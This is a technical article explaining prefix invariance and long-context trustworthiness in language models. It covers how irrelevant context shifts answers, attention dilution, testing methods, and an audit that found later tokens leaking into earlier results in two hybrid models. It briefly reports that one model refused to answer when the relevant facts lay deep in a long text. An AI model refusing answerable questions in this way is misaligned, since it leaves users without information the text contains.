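# Prefix Invariance and Long-Context Trustworthiness in Language Models

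## What prefix invariance and long-context trustworthiness mean

Prefix invariance and long-context trustworthiness are properties of large language models that concern how they handle the text around a question. In the more familiar of its two senses, prefix invariance means that a model's answer stays the same when irrelevant text is put in front of the question. Long-context trustworthiness means that a model continues to answer correctly, represent its sources accurately and follow its instructions as its input grows from a few lines to the length of several books. Tests of knowledge or reasoning usually present each question without the surrounding text that models receive in most real use, so a high score guarantees neither property.

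### How a model reads its context

A language model works on tokens, units of text that are usually a word or part of a word. From a sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, until the draw produces a special token that ends the text. The probability of a whole text is therefore a product, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) sets out formally. For a text of three tokens:

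p(y₁ y₂ y₃) = p(y₁) · p(y₂ | y₁) · p(y₃ | y₁ y₂) · p(end | y₁ y₂ y₃)

Everything to the right of a bar is the context for that step. The question is part of this context, along with a developer's instructions, a web page or a message from an hour ago. They all enter the formula as one sequence, and any token in it can shift the probabilities of every token that follows.

*Prefix-LM* (Zaccone, Trost and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works in two phases. The model first processes the whole prompt in parallel and stores its intermediate results for each token in a cache. It then generates text, passing only the newest token through the network at each step. The network uses the cached results for all earlier tokens and adds the new token's results to the cache. The model does not revise results it has already stored.

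The context window is the most text a model can take into account for one answer, including the answer itself. Anthropic's *Context windows*, part of the developer documentation for the Claude models, lists what it contains: the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), every message so far, documents and images, descriptions of the available tools, the results those tools return, and the model's own output, including its written reasoning. Each new request in a conversation includes the earlier turns, so the context grows. Much of this text is hidden from the user. Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, a simulated session with the company's programming tool Claude Code, begins with a 4,200-token system prompt that the user never sees.

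Agents fill the context window fastest because each file they open and each error message they receive becomes part of the input for the next step, whether or not it still matters. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an agent as a language model using tools autonomously in a loop. When the window is nearly full, the system may use compaction, in which the model summarises the history and work continues from the summary. The agent's later decisions then depend partly on its own account of what it did earlier.

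Context windows are now very large. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a window of one million tokens for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2026. That is enough for several long novels. A 50-token question at the end of a full window is one part in 20,000 of the input.

### Two senses of prefix invariance

The strict sense rules out influence that runs backwards, from later text to earlier text. Inside the model, each token has an internal state, a long list of numbers that successive layers of the network refine. Write h(x, t) for the state at position t when the input is x. Prefix invariance in the strict sense is then the requirement that, for any two inputs x and x′,

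if x₁ … xₜ = x′₁ … x′ₜ, then h(x, t) = h(x′, t) at every layer.

The sentences "He walked to the bank to fish" and "He walked to the bank to borrow" differ only in the last word. A human reader who reaches that word can go back and reinterpret "bank", but the model's state at "bank" must be the same in both sentences. Information from the last word about which kind of bank is meant can appear only at that word's position or later.

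Ordinary training depends on this requirement. During training, a model predicts every token of a passage from the tokens before it, all in one pass, with the true continuation in the same input. If a programming error lets later text affect earlier positions, the model can partly read off the token it should be predicting. Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Mask Is Not the Model* that the usual measures of progress then improve, since training loss falls and error on held-out text may fall too. The fault shows only when the model writes freely, with no later text to draw on. Reusing the cache depends on the same property, because stored results for early tokens would be out of date if later tokens could change them.

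The behavioural sense concerns influence in the normal direction, from earlier text to later text, and asks that some of it have no effect. Let x be a question and c an irrelevant prefix, text that carries no information about the right answer. Then

D( P(answer | x), P(answer | c, x) ) ≤ ε,

where P is the model's probability distribution over answers, D is some measure of the distance between two distributions, and ε is a tolerance. The definition compares distributions because a model that draws its tokens at random can give two different answers to the same input. One changed answer may be nothing but the luck of the draw. The tolerance is there because even a harmless extra sentence will usually nudge the probabilities a little.

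For example, in *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) have a model complete "The capital of Germany is" and vary the text before it. They record how the model's raw score for "Berlin" changes. The model converts this score into a probability by comparing it with the scores of all other tokens.

| Kind of context | Text in front | Change in score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|
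| Golden (states the answer) | Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| Counterfactual (states a false answer) | The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |
| Related (same kind of fact, other subject) | The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Irrelevant (unrelated sentence) | Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Random (stray word) | Calculator. | −0.2 |

If all other scores stayed the same, a fall of 1.1 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to about a third. The answer might not change, since "Berlin" may have been far ahead to begin with. But the sentence about computers has no bearing on German geography, and a model that met the behavioural standard with a tight tolerance would hardly react to it. Deciding what counts as "irrelevant" takes some judgment, as the row about France shows. The fact that Paris is the capital of France doesn't identify the capital of Germany, but it does show what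 form of answer the sentence calls for, so Kukreja and colleagues put it in a separate class.

Cases are harder when the added text is closely related to the question. In *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models*, Kumar, Flint and colleagues (2026) ask models to choose "he" or "she" in a sentence about a mechanic whose gender the text doesn't specify. Before that sentence, they add another about the same mechanic and a customer, with a pronoun for the customer. The added sentence is part of the same story, but the customer's gender is not evidence of the mechanic's.

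The two senses are easy to confuse because both use the word "prefix". The strict sense requires the prefix to stay fixed while later text varies, whereas the behavioural sense requires the answer to stay fixed while the prefix varies. A model can have the first property and lack the second. For example, "Computers are useful" comes before the blank that "Berlin" should fill, so it can affect a correctly built model's answer. Engineers build the strict property into the computation, and a program either has it or does not. The behavioural property depends on what the model learned in training, and it comes in degrees.

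The terminology is also inconsistent. Kim and colleagues, who audited the code of released models, use "prefix invariance" only for the strict sense. Work on the behavioural sense mostly avoids the term. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, refer to "context-induced instability" and robustness to irrelevant context, while Kumar and colleagues prefer "contextual" or "pragmatic" invariance. Kumar and colleagues compare the distribution of a model's responses, as in the formula above, whereas Zhang and colleagues compare the model's chance of being right. The latter is a weaker requirement, since a model that swaps one wrong answer for another scores the same on that measure. Zaccone and colleagues use "prefix invariance" for an unrelated design in which the internal states of a small model form the opening segment of a larger model's states, so that a system can switch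 to the larger model without repeating work.

### Long-context trustworthiness

Long-context trustworthiness has no agreed definition, and researchers have measured different parts of it under different names. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) measures how accuracy changes with total input length, adding irrelevant material while keeping the passages that contain the answer. Anthropic's engineers use the narrower term "context rot" for a decline in a model's ability to recall information from its context as the number of tokens rises. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) examines safety, particularly whether agents with long contexts still refuse what they should refuse.

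*Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) scores models separately on extracting stated facts, drawing inferences from them, and faithfulness, meaning the absence of fabrication. Separate scores are useful because a model can do better on one measure at the expense of another. In that study, ChatGPT-5-mini tended to refuse to answer when the relevant facts lay deep in the text. Refusing doesn't reduce faithfulness, because nothing is fabricated, but it leaves the user without a fact that the text contains.

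Even a single component of trustworthiness can be hard to measure. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), which covers reasoning but not long inputs, finds no standard way to measure whether a model's reasoning is faithful. Studies it covers disagree on whether larger models are more or less faithful.

Long-context trustworthiness here means the degree to which a model stays as correct, faithful and obedient to instructions on long inputs as it is on short ones. This working definition covers the strands above and can still be tested. A model is faithful if what it attributes to its sources is really in them. An obedient model, for instance, still follows an instruction at the start to answer only in French two hundred pages later.

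The definition compares a model's performance on long inputs with its own performance on short ones. A model that is equally bad at a task at every length doesn't violate it, so the definition supplements accuracy but cannot replace it. A fair test keeps the task the same and changes only how much text surrounds it. If a long document poses a harder question than a short one, a drop in the score may be due to the question rather than the length.

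Behavioural prefix invariance is a natural part of long-context trustworthiness, because much of a long input will be irrelevant to any one question. But it isn't sufficient, since a model that ignored its context altogether would be perfectly invariant and useless for checking a contract. The score for "Berlin" should rise when the model reads the sentence that names Berlin as the capital, but should not change when it reads the sentence about computers.

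### Testing beyond accuracy

That pair of expectations is older than today's chatbots. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, built a testing method called CheckList around it. In an invariance test, the tester changes the input in a way that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. In a directional test, the tester makes a change that should matter and checks that the output moves the right way, or at least not the wrong way. (CheckList also has a third type, the minimum functionality test, a batch of simple cases aimed at one skill.)

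Ribeiro and colleagues tried the method on commercial services that judge whether a text is positive or negative. In one invariance test, they took tweets addressed to airlines and replaced one place name with another, such as "Cuba" with "Canada". Google's service failed on 20.8% of the tweets. A test counted as a failure only if the verdict changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, a tolerance similar to ε above. In a directional test, they added phrases such as "You are lame." to the end of a tweet, which should never make it more positive. Google's score still rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6% of cases.

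One of their invariance tests comes close to the behavioural sense of prefix invariance. They added an irrelevant sentence to the passage that a question-answering model had to read, and the model failed 9.8% of the time, although it scored 93.2 out of 100 on its standard benchmark (measured by F1, which reflects overlap with the correct answer). These systems were tiny by present standards, and their failure rates don't show how often current models fail, but the test design is still useful. The Microsoft team behind another of the services, which customers had used for years, used it to find many unknown bugs in a session of about five hours.

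Neither type of test needs an answer key, because the tester only has to know how two outputs should relate. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak, 2025) traces CheckList to it, and Kim and colleagues place their check for strict prefix invariance in the same tradition, so the two senses of the term have a common origin.

*Bring Your Own Data!* (Jain, Saifullah and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a general method for testing language models. The method transforms each passage in any collection of text, runs the model on both versions and averages the difference between the outputs. One of the paper's examples shows why invariance tests need to be paired with directional ones. A Cohere model answered "Fish" when asked what type of creature a sterlet is, and gave the same answer when asked what type of creature a sterlet is not. An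 invariance test alone would have counted the repeated answer as stability.

Later work changed the text around the question instead of the question itself. Kumar and colleagues call their version "arguably stricter" than earlier tests because the sentence the model has to judge stays exactly the same. That is a fair claim, at least in comparison with tests that reword the input, since rewording can slightly change the meaning and so justify a different answer. But CheckList's irrelevant-sentence test had already left the question unchanged in 2020, so the new version differs less from earlier tests than "arguably stricter" suggests.

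An average score cannot show whether a model has either property. Irrelevant text can make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, and these changes can cancel out in the average, as Zhang and colleagues found in current models. When an average covers inputs of mixed length, good results on short inputs can also hide failures on long ones.

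## Theoretical arguments for and against requiring the same answer

Before counting changed answers, a tester has to decide which changes are errors. Let P*(y | x) be the probability that an ideally informed reader would give to answer y after seeing only question x. A context c is irrelevant to x when

P*(y | c, x) = P*(y | x) for every possible answer y.

The asterisk marks the correct distribution, whereas P in the behavioural definition is the model's own distribution. When the equation holds, the context gives no reason for a different answer, and any shift in P beyond the tolerance is an error. When it does not hold, a model may be wrong to keep its old answer. Whether the equation holds depends on both the context and the question. "Computers are useful" is irrelevant to a question about the capital of Germany, but relevant to a request to translate the previous sentence.

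### The case for the requirement

Evaluators mostly test models on short inputs, and people then use them on long ones. Applying the short-input scores to long inputs requires some guarantee, and invariance would provide one. Suppose the distance D in the behavioural definition is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of answers. If irrelevant context never shifts a model's answer distribution by more than ε, it cannot lower the probability of a correct answer by more than ε. With ε = 0.02, a model that scores 90% on questions without added context will score at least 88% on the same questions inside any irrelevant context.

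Evaluators should test on long inputs, as a critic might reply, but they cannot test every possible context. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ different prefixes of just ten tokens. Any test samples a tiny fraction of them, and a claim about the rest again assumes that irrelevant differences between contexts don't affect the model's answers.

Agents need a tighter tolerance than chatbots. Zhang and colleagues point out that a shift at one step may trigger an irreversible action or affect later decisions. If irrelevant text can shift the probabilities at each step by up to ε, it can shift those for a sequence of n steps by up to nε. At ε = 0.02, this bound reaches 100% after 50 steps and no longer guarantees anything. Keeping the total within 10% across 200 steps requires a tolerance of 0.0005 per step.

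Users are badly placed to catch these failures. They can't see much of the context, and an answer doesn't show which part of the context influenced it. They also can't tell in advance which questions the context will affect. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, Zhang and colleagues found that changes in accuracy on individual questions had an average correlation of 0.00 between models. A question's ambiguity didn't predict whether accuracy on it would change. A model's uncertainty modestly predicted the size of the change but not its direction.

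Another argument for requiring the same answer is accountability. If a bank has a model assess loan applications one after another in a single conversation, two applicants with identical files might get different decisions because different files came before theirs. The bank could not justify the difference from either file, and an auditor who reran one application alone might not get the original decision. To reproduce it, the auditor would need the whole context, including other applicants' data.

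### The case against

In ordinary writing, earlier text is evidence about later text. It reveals the language, the kind of document, the writer's competence and the wanted style, and a model trained to predict text learns to use all of this. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) puts the idea in a formula:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

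A "concept" here is a hidden property of the text, such as the task. Because the model cannot observe it, the prediction is an average over possible concepts, weighted by how probable the prompt makes each one. For example, a prompt might list people's names with their nationalities and end with a new name. The earlier pairs contain no facts about the new person, but together they make it very likely that the wanted output is a nationality and not, say, a date of birth. The paper proves that the prediction error becomes optimal as examples accumulate, provided that each example's signal about the concept outweighs the mismatch between a string of independent examples and the text the model trained on.

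Learning from examples and distraction by irrelevant text therefore both depend on letting earlier text affect later predictions. A model that ignored every sentence about a different subject would lose the ability to learn from examples. Under the formula, this objection is weaker when the question itself settles the task, because the probability is already concentrated on one concept and the context can add little. For example, context can legitimately influence the answer to "Name the capital of Germany in one word" less than it can influence the continuation of "The capital of Germany is".

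Relevance is also open to dispute. In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) call it "too broad a concept". They list four sentences that might come before "Greece is located on the continent of": Messi is a football player, Japan is in Asia, Greece is in Asia, and "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". None contains the information needed for the right answer, but they would plainly influence a model in different ways. Some such sentences help. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, completed "In Argentina, people speak the language of" with words like "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that Russian is the primary language in Russia came first, the model's top answers shifted to "Spanish" and related words. That sentence contains no fact about Argentina, but it is still relevant by the formal condition because it makes clear that the fragment should end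 with the name of a language.

The condition is sometimes hard to apply. In Kumar and colleagues' test with the mechanic and the customer, a writer who has called the customer "she" might choose "he" for the mechanic to distinguish the two people. A reader could then treat the customer's pronoun as weak evidence about the mechanic's.

Critics can also question why the answer to the bare question should be the reference. When Zhang and colleagues put 10,000 tokens of random made-up words before GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the score of Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite rose by 8.5 points. The words contain no science, so the gain violates invariance just as a loss would, but few users would complain about it. Defenders of invariance can reply that nobody can rely on such a gain, since the same treatment lowered the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, by 2.0 points.

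Finally, a model can be perfectly invariant and still useless, like a program that answers "Berlin" to every question. Weak models can be nearly invariant too. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test, GPT-4.1's chance of being right changed by an average of only 1.0 percentage point per question. But its accuracy was 3.8%, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a model with such low accuracy has little room to get worse.

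### Pairing invariance with sensitivity

The usual reply to this last objection is to pair each invariance test with a directional one, as in CheckList. For an irrelevant context c and a relevant context r, a good model satisfies both

D( P(y | x), P(y | c, x) ) ≤ ε and P(correct | r, x) ≥ P(correct | x) + γ,

where γ is the least benefit the tester expects from real evidence. The program that always answers "Berlin" fails the second condition, and a model that follows whatever it read last fails the first. The second test works only on questions that the model doesn't already answer reliably, since otherwise the evidence has nothing to improve.

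Pairing does not settle the cases in between, such as the sentence about Russian, but testers can avoid most of them by using fully specified questions and plainly unrelated text. The case for requiring the same answer looks stronger under those conditions, because the objections about inferring the task and disputed relevance hardly apply. In other tests, a changed answer is worth examining but isn't necessarily an error.

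### How attention handles irrelevant text

The standard architecture has no built-in way to give irrelevant text zero influence. Transformers, the networks behind nearly all language models, move information between tokens through attention heads, of which Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024. At each position, a head computes a score eᵢ for every token so far and converts the scores into weights with the softmax function:

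αᵢ = exp(eᵢ/θ) / Σₖ exp(eₖ/θ)

Here θ is a positive constant called the temperature. The head's output is an average of information from all these tokens, weighted by α. The weights add up to one, and an exponential is never zero, so each added token takes a little weight from the others.

Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this dilution drives every weight towards zero as the number of tokens, n, grows. A finite vocabulary keeps all scores between fixed bounds m and M. The numerator of each weight is then at most exp(M/θ), and each of the n terms in the denominator is at least exp(m/θ), so no weight can exceed exp((M − m)/θ)/n.

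The context length at which this matters depends on the spread of the scores, M − m. In Gemma 2B, a small Google model, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.7 on a text of about 4,000 tokens. At θ = 1, that limits any single token to about 7% of the attention weight at 4,000 tokens, and to 0.03% at a million if the spread stays the same. But the widest spread in the same model was 14.8, which puts the limit above 100% even at a million tokens, so the theorem doesn't yet constrain the sharpest heads at the context lengths now in use.

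Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, observed dilution directly. They trained a small model to pick the right document out of as many as 10,000 in its context. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. Individual heads still ranked that document first more often than the model named it, which suggests that much of the loss in accuracy occurred after this ranking. At about a million tokens, the success rate on web-search questions rose from 0.2% to 20.0% when they scaled the attention scores with the logarithm of the number of documents and limited how many documents took part in attention. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) gives a theoretical basis for the logarithm, showing that softmax stays focused only if the gap between high and low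 scores grows with the logarithm of the length. A sparse alternative, which can set low weights to exactly zero, doesn't need a growing gap.

Diluted attention need not change the answer. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that a model can learn to represent irrelevant tokens so that the head's next step removes them. A later rescaling step can then restore the strength of what remains. Newer designs also loosen the constraint that a head's attention weights must add up to a fixed total. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) adds a learned gate that lets a head output almost nothing, so the head no longer has to put unused weight on the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) reports that 69 of the 93 layers in Kimi K3 replace softmax attention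 with a fixed-size memory. All these designs make it easier to filter out text, but the model still has to learn from training which text to filter.

### Different prompts, different internal states

Even excellent filtering would not leave the model's internal state exactly as it was without the prefix. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost surely produce different internal states at the last token. Writing r(s; w) for that state, given prompt s and model parameters w, they show that with probability one

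if s ≠ s′, then r(s; w) ≠ r(s′; w).

The proof fixes two prompts and treats the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's parameters, w. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. It is not zero everywhere, because w can be chosen so that the two states differ. Random starting parameters therefore give the two prompts different states with probability one. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, almost never maps a region with volume to one without, so this remains true after training. Because the number of prompts up to a given length is finite, the result holds for all pairs at once. Someone could still build an exception deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same initial representation. Nikolaou and colleagues found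 no two identical states in about five billion comparisons among 100,000 prompts.

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, prove that the final states of some distinct prompts become arbitrarily close as the prompts grow, until low-precision arithmetic cannot distinguish them. Their main example compares a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. In a related experiment, they asked Gemini 1.5 for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero. It began answering "one" when the row reached about 300 digits.

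von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no identical states at full precision or when rounding internal values to 8 bits, but a few at 4 bits. The hardest pairs to tell apart also moved closer together as contexts grew. Nikolaou and colleagues saw no collisions at 4 bits, but they rounded the model's parameters and not its running values, so the two findings are compatible.

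A requirement of invariance can therefore apply only to decisions, or to probabilities within a tolerance. This restriction matters little in practice, because many different internal states lead to the same answer. Merging those states would be no improvement, because the model could then fail to register a token that matters, as in the row of ones.

### Contextual entrainment

Models are also biased towards words that have already appeared in the context, an effect Niu and colleagues call contextual entrainment. Even a single random word unrelated to the question becomes more likely in the output. The words they tracked usually started with a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and context could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. The effect appeared in all five models they tested, the largest of which had 13 billion parameters, and false statements strengthened it. A hundredfold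 increase will seldom change a confident answer if the word started at 1 in 100,000, but it could decide a close one by raising a word from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10.

Entrainment explains why the score of "computers" rises, but not why the score of "Berlin" falls. Kukreja and colleagues trace part of that fall to what they call intrusion heads. When an irrelevant sentence comes first, these heads shift some of their attention onto it. The information they take from it raises the scores of its own words and has almost no direct effect on "Berlin". They lower the score of "Berlin" because they now pass on less information from the question. The twenty heads with the highest intrusion scores included none of the entrainment heads.

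Both teams then intervened on the heads, which tests the objection that useful and harmful influence are inseparable. Niu and colleagues switched off 36 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B for questions about capital cities. Context had raised the distracting word to an average rank of about 38 among possible next tokens, and switching off the heads moved it back down to about 1,290. Performance on tasks that require learning from examples fell by at most about 3%.

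Kukreja and colleagues first tried a broad repair, restoring the output of all heads in the middle layers to what it would have been without the context. This also removed 45–87% of the benefit of helpful context. Blocking only about ten heads from attending to the context largely preserved that benefit and recovered an average of 57% of the lost accuracy across four tasks. The objection therefore applies to broad repairs but much less to precise ones, at least in models of about seven or eight billion parameters. However, someone still has to specify which part of the input to block, because the method cannot determine what is relevant.

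### How much context ordinary text needs

What a model learns to do with distant text depends on how often such text matters in its training data. In *Short-Context Dominance*, Vakilian, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how often it matters, using three open models. They showed a model only the last 32 tokens before a given point, then gradually more, until it predicted the actual next token with a clear lead over the runner-up. In long documents such as government reports and book chapters, the last 96 tokens were enough in 75–80% of cases. The sample included only points where the model was right and confident with the full text, so it left out many of the hardest predictions.

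Their second measure, which is close to a test of behavioural invariance on natural text, is how much earlier text one can cut before the model's probabilities move by more than a set distance. A short context usually sufficed when the tolerance was loose, but a sizeable share of predictions needed far more of the text when it was stricter. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) likewise finds that prediction in many kinds of text keeps improving with context up to at least 10,000 characters, or several pages. The two results are consistent if most words depend on their neighbours and a minority depend on something pages back.

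Vakilian and colleagues argue that this imbalance biases models towards continuations that suit the nearby text. When they boosted words that became more likely when the model was given the whole text, Llama-3-8B's score on questions about stories rose from 24.0 to 32.0 out of 100. A model may therefore seem unaffected by a distant prefix only because it underuses distant text in general.

An invariance test can also reward a model for ignoring distant text. Sun and Hsieh (2024), in *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, shuffled the earlier part of long texts and measured how much the internal states for later words changed. Recurrent models, which carry a running summary forward instead of using attention, relied mainly on nearby text. In transformers with a common method of encoding position, distant noise affected the internal states once the input exceeded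 the training length. An invariance test with a distant prefix would therefore favour the recurrent models, whether or not they could use a distant fact. A fair paired test has to place the relevant evidence as far from the question as the irrelevant text.

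## Audits of model code: whether later text can alter earlier results

In the strict sense, prefix invariance requires that later text never change what a model computes for earlier text. Anyone who can run the model can check this without making a judgment call, whereas deciding whether a model should ignore an earlier sentence can take judgment. In August 2026, Kim and colleagues at the Korean company VIDRAFT published an audit of about twenty released models. Two of them, Zyphra's Zamba2 and Nvidia's Nemotron-H, failed.

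### What relies on the strict property

Developers often track a model's progress by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a held-out text of T tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

A lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The model processes the whole text in one pass, as in training, so a leak from later tokens makes the score look better than it should. If each prediction had full access to the next token, perplexity could fall to almost 1. The same leak can raise benchmark scores that depend on the probability the model assigns to a given answer. A team that picks the better-scoring of two designs may therefore pick the faulty one and notice only after release.

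Companies that serve models also rely on this property for prefix caching, in which their software can reuse the cache across requests that begin with the same text. *SwiftCache* (2026) gives the successive turns of a conversation as a typical case. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) estimates that an Nvidia L4 graphics card running Llama-3.1-8B has room for the caches of at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens, but 139 if 90% of every prompt is a common prefix that the software stores once.

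The serving engine vLLM stores its cache in blocks of 16 tokens. It reuses a block when a hash of the block's tokens and all the tokens before it matches. The hash doesn't cover anything after the block, so reuse is safe only if later text cannot affect the stored results. Otherwise, text that followed the prefix in one user's request could affect another user's answer.

### A test with two inputs

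Kim and colleagues developed their test after finding three such faults in a model of their own. In one case, two alignment steps that were each correct combined to expose one future token. The usual training measurements showed nothing odd, and each fault took a lot of manual debugging. The test has five steps:

1. Generate a random sequence x of T tokens.
2. Copy it and replace only the last token, which gives x′.
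3. Run the model on both sequences with the cache switched off, and record the output of every layer.
4. For each layer ℓ, find the largest difference between the two runs at any position before the last: Δ(ℓ) = max |h(x, t) − h(x′, t)| over all t < T.
5. Report the first layer where Δ exceeds a small threshold, usually 10⁻⁶. If there is none, report the model as clean.

The comparison leaves out the last position because the outputs there should differ. With the cache off, both runs follow the same path through the code, so a correct model does identical arithmetic at every earlier position and Δ is exactly zero. Kim and colleagues confirmed this bit for bit on four models. A full scan of a model with 135 million parameters took at most half a second on an ordinary processor. An engineer can use the layer number to decide where to look.

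### Hybrid models and the attention mask

The usual way to check a transformer is to inspect its causal mask, the part of the attention code that gives every later token a weight of zero. This check covers less of a hybrid model, which combines attention with methods of moving information between tokens that use less memory and computation. PyTorch's *Hybrid Models as First-Class Citizens in vLLM* (2025) explains why developers build such models: the memory for attention's cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and the time needed to process a prompt grows with the square of its length. Mamba, a common alternative to attention, carries a fixed-size summary forward from token to token and has no mask to inspect. Even in an attention layer with a correct mask, a later step that averages over the whole sequence would let later text affect earlier results.

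The running summary also complicates prefix caching. Attention layers store results for every token, so software can resume from the end of any stored block. A layer that keeps only a running summary can resume only from points where the software saved a copy. *WavePP* (2026) explains that in a model with both kinds of layer, such as Kimi K3, the reusable prefix must end at a point both caches support.

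To compare methods of checking, Kim and colleagues planted eight kinds of fault, such as shifting a layer's output one position earlier, mixing in an average over the whole sequence, or running a sum from the end of the text to the beginning. They put each kind into an early, a middle and a late layer of eight public models, for 192 trials in all. Their test identified the right layer every time. Mask inspection found none of the faults, and two of the models had no mask.

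The zero is partly a result of the design, since every planted fault changed a layer's output and left the mask unchanged. It proves that mask inspection can miss faults, but not how many real faults it would miss. Some real faults occur in attention itself. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) tracks changes to transformers, Hugging Face's open-source library of model code. In autumn 2026 the library's developers fixed two models, Doge and UMT5, in which attention could reach later tokens.

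Other checks did much better than mask inspection. Kim and colleagues compared them on 96 of the planted faults, in four models:

| Check | Faults found | Right layer named |
|---|---|---|
| Change the last token, compare every layer | 96 | 96 |
| Change the last token, compare final outputs only | 96 | 0 |
| Try several different last tokens, compare final outputs only | 96 | 0 |
| Trace gradients from earlier outputs to later positions | 96 | 96 |
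| Shuffle the second half, compare prediction error on the first | 71 | 0 |
| Inspect the attention mask | 0 | 0 |

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who only needs to know whether a model leaks can therefore compare its final outputs. The gradient method measures how sensitive earlier outputs are to small changes at later positions. It located the faults equally well, but it needs a backward pass and more memory, and every operation must support gradients. A zero gradient also doesn't prove independence, because a function can be flat at one point and still respond to a larger change.

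The shuffling check missed 25 faults, 24 of which were leaks of a single position. Such a leak crosses into the shuffled half at only one point, and the check does not score the prediction made there. The measured difference was exactly zero, so a stricter threshold would not have helped.

### False clean results

Three versions of Falcon-H1, a hybrid model from the Technology Innovation Institute, at first seemed to pass, with Δ = 0 at every layer. But when Kim and colleagues planted 24 faults in each, the test found none of them. As loaded on that machine, the models produced plausible outputs that were identical for different inputs, so they weren't responding to the text at all. Kim and colleagues did not find the cause and make no claim about whether Falcon-H1 is correct. They now accept a clean result only if the test also finds planted faults in the same loaded copy of the model. This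 positive control takes little effort, and without it they would have published three false results.

The sequences in their first round of tests were also too short, at 48 tokens. Many Mamba-type layers split the text into chunks and pass a summary from each chunk to the next. Zamba2's default chunk is 256 tokens, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. A 48-token sequence fits inside one chunk, so it doesn't test the code that connects chunks. A valid test must use sequences longer than the chunk size and any similar limit, such as the width of an attention window. Zamba2 passes at any length up to 257 tokens, so the original test would have missed its defect.

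### The defect in Zamba2 and Nemotron-H

Before running longer tests, Kim and colleagues read the source code of six models in the transformers library that use chunked layers. Four handled the link between chunks correctly. The other two, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, handled it incorrectly in the same three lines of code, identical down to the spacing. The team already knew about Zamba2's defect, but they predicted Nemotron-H's from reading the code.

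The longer tests confirmed that later tokens could alter earlier outputs. In a 512-token input to Zamba2, changing the token at position 400 altered the model's outputs from position 256 onwards. In Nemotron-H, whose chunks are 128 tokens long, Δ was exactly zero for inputs of up to 128 tokens, 0.74 at 192 tokens and 0.32 at 384. None of the models with the correct code showed this effect.

The error is a sum over the wrong index. Number the chunks 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let Sⱼ be the summary of the chunk just before chunk j. Nothing precedes the first chunk, so S₀ = 0. Let Dᵢⱼ be the fraction of that summary that remains when chunk i begins. The layer calculates this fraction from the text in between, chunks j to i − 1. The state that chunk i should receive is

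Cᵢ = Σ Dᵢⱼ Sⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i.

Each earlier summary enters with the right amount of fading, and nothing later enters at all. The faulty code sums over i instead of j, which gives chunk j the state

Cⱼ = Sⱼ · Σ Dᵢⱼ, summed over all i ≥ j.

The state that chunk 1 receives at its start now includes D₂₁, which depends on every token in chunk 1. The first chunk is unaffected because S₀ is zero, so the leak begins at position 256 in one model and 128 in the other. The faulty formula also leaves out every summary except the most recent, so these layers lose older text they should keep.

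When Kim and colleagues replaced the three lines with the correct version, Δ fell to exactly zero in both models. An untrained copy of Zamba2 leaked from the same position, so the fault was in the code, not in anything the model had learned. The effect in Zamba2 was small. It changed the raw scores for the next token by at most 0.011, which would change a token's odds by about 1%.

Two other models, Jamba-tiny and Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, showed smaller differences of about 0.00001. To find out whether these were leaks, Kim and colleagues varied the size of the change to the later token. When they made the change 10,000 times larger, Zamba2's response grew about 300-fold. The other two models' responses stayed level, as expected from rounding errors, so the team did not report the differences as defects.

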